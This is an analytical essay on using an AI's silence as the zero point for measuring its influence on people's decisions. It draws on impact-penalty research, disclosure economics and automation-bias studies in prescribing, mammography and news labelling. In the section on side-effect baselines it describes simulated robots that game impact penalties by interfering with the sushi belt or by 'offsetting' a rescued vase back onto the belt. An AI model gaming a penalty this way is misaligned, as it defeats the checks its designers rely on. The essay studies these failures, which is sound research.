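# Silence as the zero point for an AI's influence on human decisions, and the incentives it creates

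## How silence came to be the zero point of influence

People now make many decisions with an artificial intelligence (AI) system at hand. A judge reads a computed risk score before setting bail, and a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines go together. The person still decides, but the system may have changed the decision. Researchers want to measure that influence to describe what such systems do to people, and designers want to measure it so they can limit it. A common method compares what people decide after the AI's message with what they would have decided if it had produced no output. The case in which the AI says nothing, called the no-output baseline, is the zero point, and influence is the difference from it.

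Any measure of influence needs a reference point. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask, "relative to what?" Suppose that 80 in 100 people phone a pharmacist after an AI warns them about their medicines. If 80 would have phoned without the warning, it had no effect compared with silence. If all 100 had planned that morning to phone, the number fell by 20 compared with their plans. Comparing the warning with a friend's advice or a rival chatbot would give other figures.

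### Measured influence

Write D for the person's decision and m for the AI's message. Measured influence is

I(m) = d( P(D | m), P(D | no output) )

Here P(D | m) is the probability of each possible decision after the message, and P(D | no output) is the probability of each when the AI stays silent. The distance between the two, d, is zero when they match. For a yes-or-no decision, d is the absolute difference in the probability of yes. With more options, one can add up the absolute differences across all of them and halve the total, which gives the same result when there are only two options.

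In an invented example, someone is about to take two medicines together and may phone a pharmacist first. An AI assistant has information on both medicines. When it sends no message, 20% of people in this position phone, compared with 80% after a clear warning. The warning's measured influence is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

The figure describes a group. Out of a hundred people, 20 would have phoned without the warning and at least 60 phoned because of it, but the two percentages don't show which people those were. The figure also measures only the size of a change, not whether phoning rose or fell. A false reassurance that cut phoning from 20% to 5% would score 0.15, a quarter of the warning's score, and no reassurance could score more than 0.20 because phoning cannot fall below zero. The figure does not depend on intent either. Carroll and colleagues, whose definition has the same structure, deliberately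 count changes that a system causes by accident.

Silence scores exactly 0, whatever it does to the person, because when m is "no output" the formula compares a distribution with itself. If the two medicines are dangerous together and the assistant sends nothing, 80 people in 100 go ahead without phoning, and the assistant's measured influence on them is 0.

A different reference point would give silence a nonzero score. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained software agents to play games together and rewarded them for influencing one another. They measured the influence of an action or message against the listener's average behaviour over everything the other agent might have done or sent. The same baseline can be applied to the medicines example, keeping the simple difference in probability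 as the distance. If the assistant warns in a share q of cases, the average rate of phoning is 0.20 + 0.60q, so the warning scores 0.60(1 − q) and silence scores 0.60q. An assistant that warns half the time has an influence of 0.30 whether it warns or stays silent. In one of the games, an agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so by standing still it signalled to a partner who could not see the orchard that no apples had grown. Jaques and colleagues counted this as a moment of high influence. Giving silence a score of zero, as the no-output baseline does, is therefore a choice.

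### From runaway machines to human decisions

The choice of silence as the zero point comes from work on side effects, meaning damage an AI might do while pursuing a goal that doesn't mention that damage. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) wanted to give a very powerful AI a simple goal, such as filtering the spam from one email account, without the AI shutting down the internet to achieve it. Listing every forbidden harm seemed endless to them, so they proposed penalising the AI for changing the world at all, through a utility function of the form U = u − μR, where u rewards the goal, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters.

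Impact also has to be measured against something, and Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future given that the signal arrived with the future given that it did not.

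One of Armstrong and Levinstein's candidates for R leads almost directly to measured influence. It describes the world by a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference in the probability of any combination of values between the world with the AI and the world without it. If the only variable is whether one person phones a pharmacist, the largest difference is 0.60 with the invented figures. Armstrong and Levinstein also considered the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, but dropped it because it becomes infinite when something possible in one world is impossible in the other. It would also become infinite if a message led a few people to a choice nobody makes in silence, which is one reason to prefer the plain difference.

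In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pointed out that any penalty for side effects combines a baseline state with a measure of deviation from it, and that a designer can choose the two separately. They compared three baselines in small grid-like worlds with a simulated robot, and each had its own fault or complication.

The first baseline was the starting state, the world as the robot found it. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The robot has nothing to do with the sushi, but it incurs a penalty if the customer eats it, because the starting state can then no longer be reached. The robot therefore does better by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The penalty includes changes the robot did not cause, so the robot gains by preventing them.

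The problem goes away if the baseline is the state the world would have reached had the robot done nothing from the start, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But this baseline creates another problem, called offsetting. In a second test, a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken had the robot done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The robot can collect its reward and then remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt.

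The third baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had acted as it did until a moment ago and then done nothing. The robot is penalized once for each action, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing its work. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline also includes the breakage, so the robot is never penalized for it. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by projecting both the actual world and the baseline forward, assuming the robot does nothing further, and comparing the projections.

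All three baselines have counterparts in a conversation. Suppose the assistant warns about the medicines, which raises the person's chance of phoning from 20% to 80%, and then adds that the risk is small, which lowers it to 50%. The conversation has an influence of 0.30 if the baseline is silence throughout. If the baseline is silence at the last step, the first message scores 0.60 and the second 0.30. If the baseline is the starting state, meaning what the person intended on opening the packet, the result also depends on whatever else happened in the meantime, such as reading the leaflet. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reject a person's initial state as a baseline for this reason in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good, as when a reader of the news becomes better informed. For a single message,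 silence throughout and silence at the last step are the same, so the formula for I(m) can simply use "no output".

The last-step baseline still misses the later effects of earlier actions, a weakness that matters more for conversation than for vases. In a 2020 Alignment Forum post, Krakovna gave the example of a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the robot has opened the door, the baseline includes the open door, so the robot has no reason to close it. The same problem arises when an assistant tells a user in the morning, "I'll let you know if anything looks wrong." That evening, its silence may influence the user considerably, but a comparison with silence at the last step will show zero influence.

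Carroll and colleagues moved the inaction baseline from rooms to people. They work in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy, that is, a rule for choosing actions, by collecting reward. In their model the person has a reward function too. It records how that person would rate the system's actions, and it shifts with preferences, beliefs and emotions. They assume an inaction policy that always takes the do-nothing action. The natural evolution of the person's reward function is the probability distribution over the paths it might follow under that policy. A policy influences the person if it produces any other distribution:

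P(path | policy) ≠ P(path | inaction policy)

Their running example is a man called Bob. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which make him want more of them, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his natural state. Showing him the theories counts as influence even though the later Bob is glad to have seen them.

This definition gives a yes or no answer about the whole course of a person's wants, whereas measured influence gives an amount for one decision. Both use the same reference point, inaction. Carroll and colleagues concede that an inaction policy is hard to ground in practice, but they defend it as a tool for theoretical analysis and add that designers should be even more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. Their example is social media. To find out what a platform's ranking algorithm amplifies, researchers need a neutral feed to compare it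 with, and they have variously used posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, another recommender system and no platform at all.

Most of these proposals fit one template. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write it as the designer's reward minus λ times the deviation from the baseline. When the deviation is I(m), the subtracted term λI(m) is an influence penalty, and λ sets its weight. Training a system with this penalty gives it an incentive to keep people's decisions close to what they would be if it stayed silent.

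### Two silent worlds

An AI "doing nothing" can mean two things. In the absent-AI world, the system does not exist or nobody ever switched it on. In the silent-this-time world, people know that the system exists and could have spoken, but it said nothing.

The literature often treats an AI that does nothing as equivalent to one that is off or absent. Krakovna and colleagues define the do-nothing action as having the same effect as the robot being off for that step. The discussion under the post that Flo summarised describes the "doing nothing" baseline as analogous to never deploying the agent. Carroll and colleagues build their definitions on a do-nothing action, and later describe the same comparison as one with the system not existing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, treats the world where the AI was never on and the world where it outputs an empty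 string as versions of one baseline. But an empty string is an output that a user receives from a running system, usually after asking a question.

Treating an inactive AI as equivalent to an absent one is harmless for a robot among vases, since vases expect nothing of it. With people it is a real error, and a few authors noticed this early. Lindner and colleagues note in a footnote that never deploying an agent differs slightly from having it do nothing, because its presence can influence the environment. Armstrong and Levinstein had already tried to remove this difference by suggesting that the AI be sealed in a box so that people could not see whether it was active. Any visible impact would then come from its decisions rather than its existence. They also doubted that the absent-AI world would last, since people who found the machine off would probably try turning it on again.

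Another line of work uses as its comparison a world where the system is silent this time. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a question-answering system that earns reward only on the rare occasions when nobody gets to read its answer, so that it gains nothing by steering its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same design as optimising reward in the counterfactual world where no one reads the answer. In that world, people know that the system exists and have just asked it a question. Armstrong and O'Rourke saw that the comparison fails if those people take the same question to a second system, because the first system's silence is then no longer a world without AI influence. The person with the two medicines, for example, may have another chatbot to ask on the same phone.

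How far apart the two worlds lie depends on what people expect. In the absent-AI world a person decides from the packet, the leaflet and habit. In the silent-this-time world the person has all of these and one fact more: the assistant could have spoken and did not. Extend the invented example. Suppose that with no assistant in existence 30% of people would phone the pharmacist. Suppose too that once the assistant exists, a share e of people expect it to speak up about dangerous combinations, and that only 10% of them phone when it stays quiet. The others expect nothing from it and phone at the old rate. The rate of phoning in the silent-this-time world is then

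0.30 × (1 − e) + 0.10 × e = 0.30 − 0.20e

When half of the people expect a warning, the rate is 20%, as in the original example. The same warning now scores 0.60 compared with a world where the AI is silent this time, and 0.50 compared with a world without the AI. The 0.10 difference is the effect of the silence itself, which the first comparison sets to zero. In this model, the two worlds are the same only at e = 0, when nobody expects anything from the AI.

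In real cases, some people might read silence as a malfunction and phone more often while others phone less, so the two rates could match by accident. Low expectations of the AI are not always enough to make the rates match, either. If pharmacies cut their telephone hours because customers had moved to chatbots, the change would affect even a person who had never used one. But an AI that people rely on for warnings will almost always make the two rates differ.

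### The case for the baseline

The no-output baseline has stayed in use despite this, partly because it leaves out what would have happened anyway. The 20 people in 100 who phone without any prompting do not count towards the warning's influence, just as the customer who was always going to eat the sushi does not count against the robot. In the discussion of the post that Flo summarised, Krakovna says that this filtering is the baseline's only purpose, and that the baseline identifies what happens by default without implying that it should happen.

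That modesty is an advantage, because nobody has to settle which influence is good before measuring how much there is. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that research on side effects pursues a minimal kind of value alignment. She said human values are complicated and hard to specify, whereas a general rule such as low impact might be easier to capture. Similarly, philosophers disagree about where advice ends and manipulation begins, but a designer who only has to estimate two probabilities doesn't need to resolve that dispute.

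The measure does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A commenter under Krakovna's post objected that letting someone die by doing nothing seems different from simply doing nothing. The reply was that if no one had ever deployed the agent and somebody died in the meantime, the death would not count as part of the agent's impact. This is a fair answer for a machine with no duties to anyone, but a weaker one for an assistant that people consult about their medicines. It also relies on a comparison with a world without the AI. Lindner and colleagues raise a related problem for impact measures in general. Doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot, but a system driving a car on a motorway would crash. They also argue that a penalty cannot work well for long without some notion of which changes are bad. The baseline therefore lets designers postpone a theory of good influence,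 but they may still need one.

The choice of silence also reflects a moral intuition. A person whom nobody has advised, nudged or flattered seems to make their own decision in a way that a prompted person may not. Carroll and colleagues' word "natural" draws on the same intuition. It has obvious limits, since people without an AI are still influenced by advertisers, relatives and things they have read, but it is still a persuasive reason to treat the AI's contribution as the thing to measure.

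The last, practical advantage is that an experiment can estimate the influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or may go free on a signature. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment, combined with a fixed formula, recommends one or the other. The researchers had the recommendation computed for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random subset. Each case has two potential decisions, one with the recommendation and one without, but only one of them happens. Random assignment makes the two groups of cases comparable, so the difference between their average decisions estimates the influence.

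The tool's two recommendations shifted the judge's decisions in opposite directions, so their effects nearly cancelled in the overall rate of cash bail. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of the 943 hearings without the recommendation and in 25.6% of the 948 hearings with it. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. Where it recommended release on a signature, cash bail fell from about 15% to 11% when the judge could see the recommendation. Overall, the judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it, with a standard error of 2.0 points. An AI's influence therefore has to be measured separately for each message, by comparing cases in which it sent the message with cases in which it was silent but would have sent the same message.

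The trial also measured influence separately from benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendations did not significantly help the judge tell which arrested people would miss court or commit new crimes.

Trials of this design estimate the silent-this-time world. In the hearings without a recommendation, the judge still knew that the tool existed and had seen its output in other cases. To estimate the absent-AI world, researchers would need a court that had never adopted the tool, or records from before it arrived, and they would lose the protection of random assignment. In Dane County the gap between the two worlds may well have been small, because the recommendation was withheld at random and the judge could infer nothing about the defendant from its absence. This may not hold for an assistant that chooses when to speak, because people may be able to infer something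 from its silence.

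## Why silence tells people something

In Dane County, chance determined whether the judge saw a recommendation, but an assistant that warns about dangerous medicines usually stays silent for a reason. A user who knows roughly how the assistant behaves can infer the likely reason from its silence, and may then decide differently.

### The arithmetic of a missing warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the inference. Suppose that 10% of the combinations people take are dangerous. The assistant warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, about 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 combinations, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The assistant warns about 90 of the dangerous ones and 45 of the safe ones, and it stays silent on the other 10 dangerous ones and 855 safe ones. Someone who gets no warning therefore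 has one of 865 combinations, of which 10 are dangerous:

P(danger | silence) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.010 / 0.865 ≈ 0.012

The probability of danger has fallen from 10% to about 1.2%, and the assistant has sent nothing.

People who draw this inference have good reason to act on it. Suppose now that 20% of people would phone the pharmacist if no assistant existed, but only 5% phone when the assistant exists and stays silent. The share who phone has fallen by 15 percentage points, yet the measured influence is still 0, because the baseline is a world where the assistant exists and stays silent this time.

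Silence is evidence whenever the assistant is more likely to stay silent in one situation than in another. In this example, it is silent on 95% of safe combinations and 10% of dangerous ones, so silence is 9.5 times as likely when the combination is safe. If the two rates were equal, neither silence nor a warning would change the 10% probability of danger. For a user who knows the rates, the revised probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the original one, so if a warning raises the probability of danger, silence must lower it. Here, a warning occurs for 13.5% of combinations and raises the probability by 57 points, to 67%, while silence occurs for the other 86.5% and lowers it by about 9 points.

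Better detection strengthens the effect. If the assistant caught only half of the dangerous combinations, silence would lower the probability of danger to 5.5%. If it caught 99%, silence would lower it to about 0.1%. So as an assistant becomes more reliable, what happens when it stays silent is likely to differ more from what would have happened without an AI.

Much of this influence is welcome. Of the 855 people with a safe combination and no warning, about 171 would have phoned without the assistant. With it, about 43 do, so about 128 people are spared a needless call. The harm falls on the 10 people whose dangerous combination the assistant missed. Two of them would have phoned without the assistant, and the expected number with it is 0.5.

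The calculation uses the assistant's real warning rates, but people act on the rates they imagine. Someone who wrongly believes a chatbot checks every medicine they mention may be reassured by its silence even though it checked nothing.

### When the sender would rather not speak

The economists Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed silence from sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do and have a motive to keep quiet. In the basic version of the argument, a seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, because whatever the seller reveals comes with proof.

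Suppose that goods come in five equally common qualities, numbered 1 to 5, and that buyers pay whatever quality they expect on average. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get more by proving their quality, so they do. The silent sellers now have only 1s, 2s and 3s, which average 2, and buyers who realise this will pay only 2. A seller with a 3 then gains by proving it. That lowers the average among silent sellers to 1.5, so a seller with a 2 proves it too. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from proof, so buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality. Economists call this process unravelling. Buyers in Milgrom's model likewise expect anything the salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

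Listeners interpret silence by asking what the speaker would have said if things had been different. Silence from a seller is bad news because the seller would have announced high quality, while silence from the medicine assistant is good news because it would have announced danger.

Complete unravelling happens only if proof is free, buyers follow the reasoning to its end, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Suppose that only half of the sellers can prove their quality and that buyers cannot tell which half. Sellers with proof of a 3, 4 or 5 will show it. The silent group then contains every seller without proof, whose goods average 3, and the sellers hiding a 1 or a 2. Its average is about 2.6, so silence still lowers the price, but by much less than before. An AI's silence is often mixed in the same way. The system may have found nothing wrong, may not have checked, or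 may have lost its connection, so its silence is still evidence, but weaker evidence than if the reason were known.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, so a sender with a low number had a reason to hide it.

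Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so disclosure did not unravel completely. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about undisclosed numbers unless they had repeated feedback. In theory, a receiver should guess 1 when the sender is silent. If senders hid their 1s and 2s equally often, the right guess would be 1.5. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would guess 3. A receiver who guesses too high may therefore have lowered the guess in response to silence, but not by enough.

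The results of Jin and colleagues are thus a reason not to infer the effect of a silence directly from Bayes' rule. The rule gives what a well-informed person should conclude, but only observation can show how much real people change their beliefs. Everyday use may also seldom provide the corrective feedback that receivers needed in the laboratory. For example, a patient who doesn't phone and comes to no harm has learned very little about whether the assistant checked.

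### Relying on a quiet alarm

Engineers met the same problem with alarms. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means leaving out precautions while it is quiet. How much people should comply depends on the share of alarms that are real, which is 67% in the medicine example, and how much they should rely on silence depends on the share of silences that are safe, which is 98.8%.

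If 80% of people phone after a warning, 20% phone when they have no assistant, and 5% phone when their assistant stays silent, then compared with having no assistant, the warning raises phoning by 60 points (compliance) and silence lowers it by 15 (reliance). The silent-this-time baseline adds the two together and assigns all 75 points to the warning. To separate them, an experiment needs a group of people who have no assistant.

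*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports such a comparison in a setting close to the medicine example. The researchers asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one serious mistake, such as a wrong dose or two drugs that should not be taken together. The system flagged the mistake for some patients and missed it for others, and for the rest the students knew that no checker was running. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to these three conditions.

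Students missed 49.1% of the mistakes with no checker, 8.3% with a working checker, and 77.8% when the checker was running but failed to flag the mistake. Missed interactions between two drugs rose from 28 with no checker to 60 with a failing one, over roughly similar numbers of cases. The students had a drug reference one click away, and they had instructions to always double-check because the alerts were occasionally wrong.

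The formula for measured influence gives the failing checker a score of about 0.29 relative to the condition without a checker. Some of that influence may not come from silence, because the failing checker also raised one false alarm about a safe drug in the same scenarios. The false alarm could have distracted students from the real mistake or persuaded them that the checker was working. The participants were students with little practice, and no real patient was at risk. The gap between the two conditions is still large, and it appeared for both short and long lists of drugs.

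The checker was still worth having on these figures. It prevented about 41 mistakes in 100 when it worked and added about 29 in 100 when it failed, so the students would have done better without it only if it had missed well over half of all mistakes. Lyell and colleagues warn, however, that people tend to rely more on automation that is more accurate, which would make each of its rarer failures more harmful.

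### Scans without a mark

For decades, radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD) software that marks areas of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that may need a closer look and is silent about the rest. In a British trial, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers readers caught or how many healthy women they called back. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) suspected that this average obscured some effects of the software, and they built a test set with many cases it had got wrong.

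The set held 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty professional readers saw the cases with the software's output. Their results were so poor that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without it.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
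|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with no mark | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software caught the unmarked cancers less than half as often as readers without it. For two of these cancers, none of the 20 readers with the software called the patient back, while six readers without it called back one patient and four called back the other. The software's silence helped on healthy cases, where it seems to have correctly reassured readers.

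Two problems with the comparison may have inflated the 25-point gap, though neither accounts for all of it. Senior readers later judged that six of the cancers, four of them unmarked, were probably impossible to see on film. With those six removed, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% with the software and 54% without it. The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the first. Readers with the software did 9 points worse even on correctly marked cancers, although that difference was not statistically significant. If it reflects a weaker group of readers, perhaps 16 of the original 25 points are due to the missing marks.

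Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The software was meant to help readers find abnormalities, not judge what they were, so the second explanation would mean that they used its silence as a diagnosis.

Both habits were understandable. The software put about two marks on an average case, so an unmarked case was unusual. All 20 readers had used the software in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked healthy cases. An unmarked case in those sets had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 4 chance of being a cancer, compared with 1 in 3 for all cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, or 1 in 3. The readers had learned what silence meant under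 one set of rates, and the researchers changed the rates without telling them. Ten of the readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

The trade publication Patient Care reported a similar pattern in a separate mammography study. Among cancers that appeared within a year, radiologists found 37.4% of those the computer didn't mark when they worked without its help, and 30.1% when they worked with it. They found 82.7% of the marked cancers without help and 83.1% with it. The overall detection rate fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62%, much as the bail recommendations in Dane County hardly changed the overall rate of cash bail.

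Studies from 2026 suggest that newer software has not removed the problem, though the evidence is thinner. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer* reports that readers caught fewer cancers on prostate scans when they had AI help, and that the drop was greatest among the less experienced. In one case, a reader scored a faint spot 3 out of 5 for suspicion, then lowered the score to 2 after the AI found no lesion there, and a biopsy then found cancer. The AI also displayed a low risk score, so its silence was not the only information it gave the reader.

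*Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI* tested three radiologists on 76 cancers no larger than a centimetre. The radiologists found 89.5% of the cancers without AI and 86.8% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Their average false alarms fell from 0.33 to 0.18 with AI. The detection rates combine cancers that the AI flagged with cancers it did not, so they could hide opposite effects in the two groups.

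*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* points the other way. It examined screening in which a second reader reviews a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from an AI rather than a colleague, so people do not defer to machines in every arrangement. But this AI was as good as the human readers at catching cancers and worse at clearing healthy women. Many of the errors that readers overturned were therefore probably false alarms, which makes the finding more about compliance than reliance.

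How much an AI's silence matters depends on what it leaves unmentioned. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considered letting an AI rule out low-risk mammograms so that no radiologist would read them. Of the 85,220 scans it would have ruled out, 223 had cancers, or about 0.26%. A radiologist who is reassured by such a rule-out is nearly always right. But radiologists had called back 141 of those 223 women. If radiologists kept reading the scans but looked less closely because of the AI's verdict, they could miss those 141 women's cancers.

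### Headlines without a label

The mammogram readers were trained professionals using a tool they knew. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found the same kind of inference among ordinary people looking at news. Social media companies attach warnings to some false stories, but checkers can examine only a fraction of what people post. A reader who sees no warning on an unchecked story may conclude that it was checked and passed.

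A simplified version of their model shows why. Let p be a reader's belief that a headline is true before looking for a label, and c the chance that checkers have examined it. Assume that the checkers make no mistakes and label only the false stories. Then

P(true | no label) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

A missing label raises the reader's belief above p whenever c is above zero and the reader had some doubt to begin with. If p is 50% and c is 75%, the belief rises to 80%. Pennycook and colleagues also allow for mistaken checks and reach the same conclusion.

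Their first experiment, with 5,271 participants recruited online, put a discreet "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. The effect on the untagged false headlines was real but tiny. Their average perceived accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.229, compared with 0.220 in a group that saw no tags. The tags lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried them only to 0.187. Of the participants who answered a question about untagged headlines, 21.5% said that these had been checked and verified.

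In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines carried a bold "FALSE" stamp, which the instructions explained, that figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones and rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones. Intended sharing of true headlines, none of which had a stamp, also rose, from 40.9% to 44.5%. These were stated intentions in a survey, so the size of the effect on a real platform could differ.

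A third group saw "FALSE" stamps on three-quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true ones. The extra willingness to share unstamped headlines vanished in this group, and even reversed slightly. The model predicts the disappearance, because when checkers label true and false stories at the same rate, a missing label is equally likely for both, and the formula returns the reader's original p. This is good evidence that people inferred something from the missing stamp, since a vaguer effect, such as warnings changing people's mood, would have no obvious reason to disappear when some stamps said "TRUE".

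The stamps did more good than harm in this experiment because they covered most of the false headlines. With the same effect sizes, they would do more harm than good if they covered less than about a third, although people who knew that coverage was so poor would presumably infer less from a missing stamp. Similarly, when only some AI-made images are labelled, a viewer may take an unlabelled one for a photograph.

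If the baseline is silence about this one headline, leaving the headline unstamped counts as zero influence. The 6.4-point rise in sharing appears only when we compare against people who saw no stamps on any headline.

### Whether silence is the AI's doing

A defender of the baseline can accept these results and still object that the AI did nothing, because the radiologist chose not to look again and the patient chose not to phone. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that hospital records encourage this view. They coin the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating a missing alert as evidence of safety. When this trust leads a clinician to miss a diagnosis, they argue, the record shows a human oversight and no trace of the AI. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no new data, but the mammography study illustrates the problem they describe. Each extra cancer that readers missed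 would have looked like an ordinary error, and the pattern was visible only in comparison with readers who had no software.

Philosophers have long argued over whether a failure to act can cause anything. In a standard example, a gardener agrees to water someone's plants and doesn't, and the plants die. They would have lived if either the gardener or the postman had watered them, but few people would say that the postman killed them. On one view, an omission is a cause only if people expected the act or had a right to it. On another, the postman's omission is also a cause, and expectations only affect which causes people mention. Some philosophers deny that omissions cause anything and would say only that the plants died because nobody watered them. Whichever view is right, only the gardener is at fault.

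This supports the baseline for systems in the postman's position. Nobody expects a chess program to give information about a user's medicines, so zero is the right score for its silence. An assistant that people use to check their medicines is closer to the gardener.

The gardener's case is still weaker than the assistant's, because the plants would also have died if there had been no gardener. Suppose, though, that a neighbour had planned to water them but stayed at home on hearing that the gardener had agreed to do it. Then the gardener's agreement made things worse. Phoning fell from 20% to 5% in the same way, since people dropped a precaution of their own because the assistant was there. Explaining the fall doesn't require a theory of omissions, because building the assistant and giving it to people are ordinary actions with ordinary effects.

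The law treats reliance in a similar way. In common-law countries a bystander generally has no duty to warn a stranger of danger, but a manufacturer must usually warn customers about its products' hazards. A duty to warn can also arise when one party has led another to rely on it. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart*, an American case from 1930, a train hit a truck at a crossing where the railroad kept a watchman, who gave no warning until it was too late. An injured passenger knew that a watchman was usually there, and the appeals court upheld the judgment in his favour. The railroad was liable because it had led travellers to take the lack of a warning as a sign that the crossing was safe.

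Contracts can also create a duty to speak. *Exposure to the unexpected*, an economic study of information-gathering before a deal, cites a 2010 Australian ruling on good faith. The court held that parties need not sacrifice their own commercial interests but must cooperate, which includes disclosing information in a reasonable way.

A duty to speak doesn't always lead people to speak more. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who owes damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of detection increases. A plausible reason is that buyers who can claim compensation risk less when a seller is silent, so they will pay more, which makes silence more profitable.

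The work on omissions therefore leaves silence valid as a baseline for a narrower purpose. Among people who already have an assistant, the world where it stays silent this time is a sound reference point for how much a particular message changes their decisions. A designer choosing between two wordings of a warning needs no other baseline. But this baseline cannot measure what the assistant's presence has already changed, which requires a comparison with a world where the assistant is absent.

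The absent-AI comparison has a problem when people's expectations of an AI come from somewhere else. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a chatbot checks every medicine its users mention, and some of them stop phoning their pharmacists. The comparison counts the whole drop in calls as the chatbot's influence. That correctly describes what happens to people once the chatbot exists, but it seems unfair to blame the chatbot for it, at least until the system or its makers learn of the mistake and could correct it.

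## What people do when an AI defers to them

When an AI assistant says nothing, people have to guess why. Some designers avoid this by having the system tell people that it is withholding its judgement on a case and that they should decide alone. Researchers call this deferral, abstention or selective prediction. It seems a safer zero point than silence, because nobody who reads the message should mistake it for a sign that nothing is wrong.

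A rule determines which cases the system defers. In a simple version, the AI gives each case a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a photograph contains an animal. The AI is usually right when the score is near 0 or 1 and often wrong when it is in the middle, so the system defers when the score falls between two thresholds. The designer picks the thresholds that make people and AI together most accurate without deferring more cases than people have time to review.

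That choice depends on how well people do with the deferred cases. If the AI decides a share c of the cases by itself, then

combined accuracy = c × (AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + (1 − c) × (people's accuracy on the cases it defers)

Most evaluations take the last term from old records. Researchers collect the decisions that people and the AI made separately on the same cases, then calculate how accurate the two would have been together. Suppose an AI keeps 80% of cases and gets 95% of them right, and people working alone got 70% of the rest right. The calculated accuracy is 90%. If telling people that the AI had deferred lowered their accuracy on those cases to 60%, the real figure would be 88%, and the old records would not show the difference.

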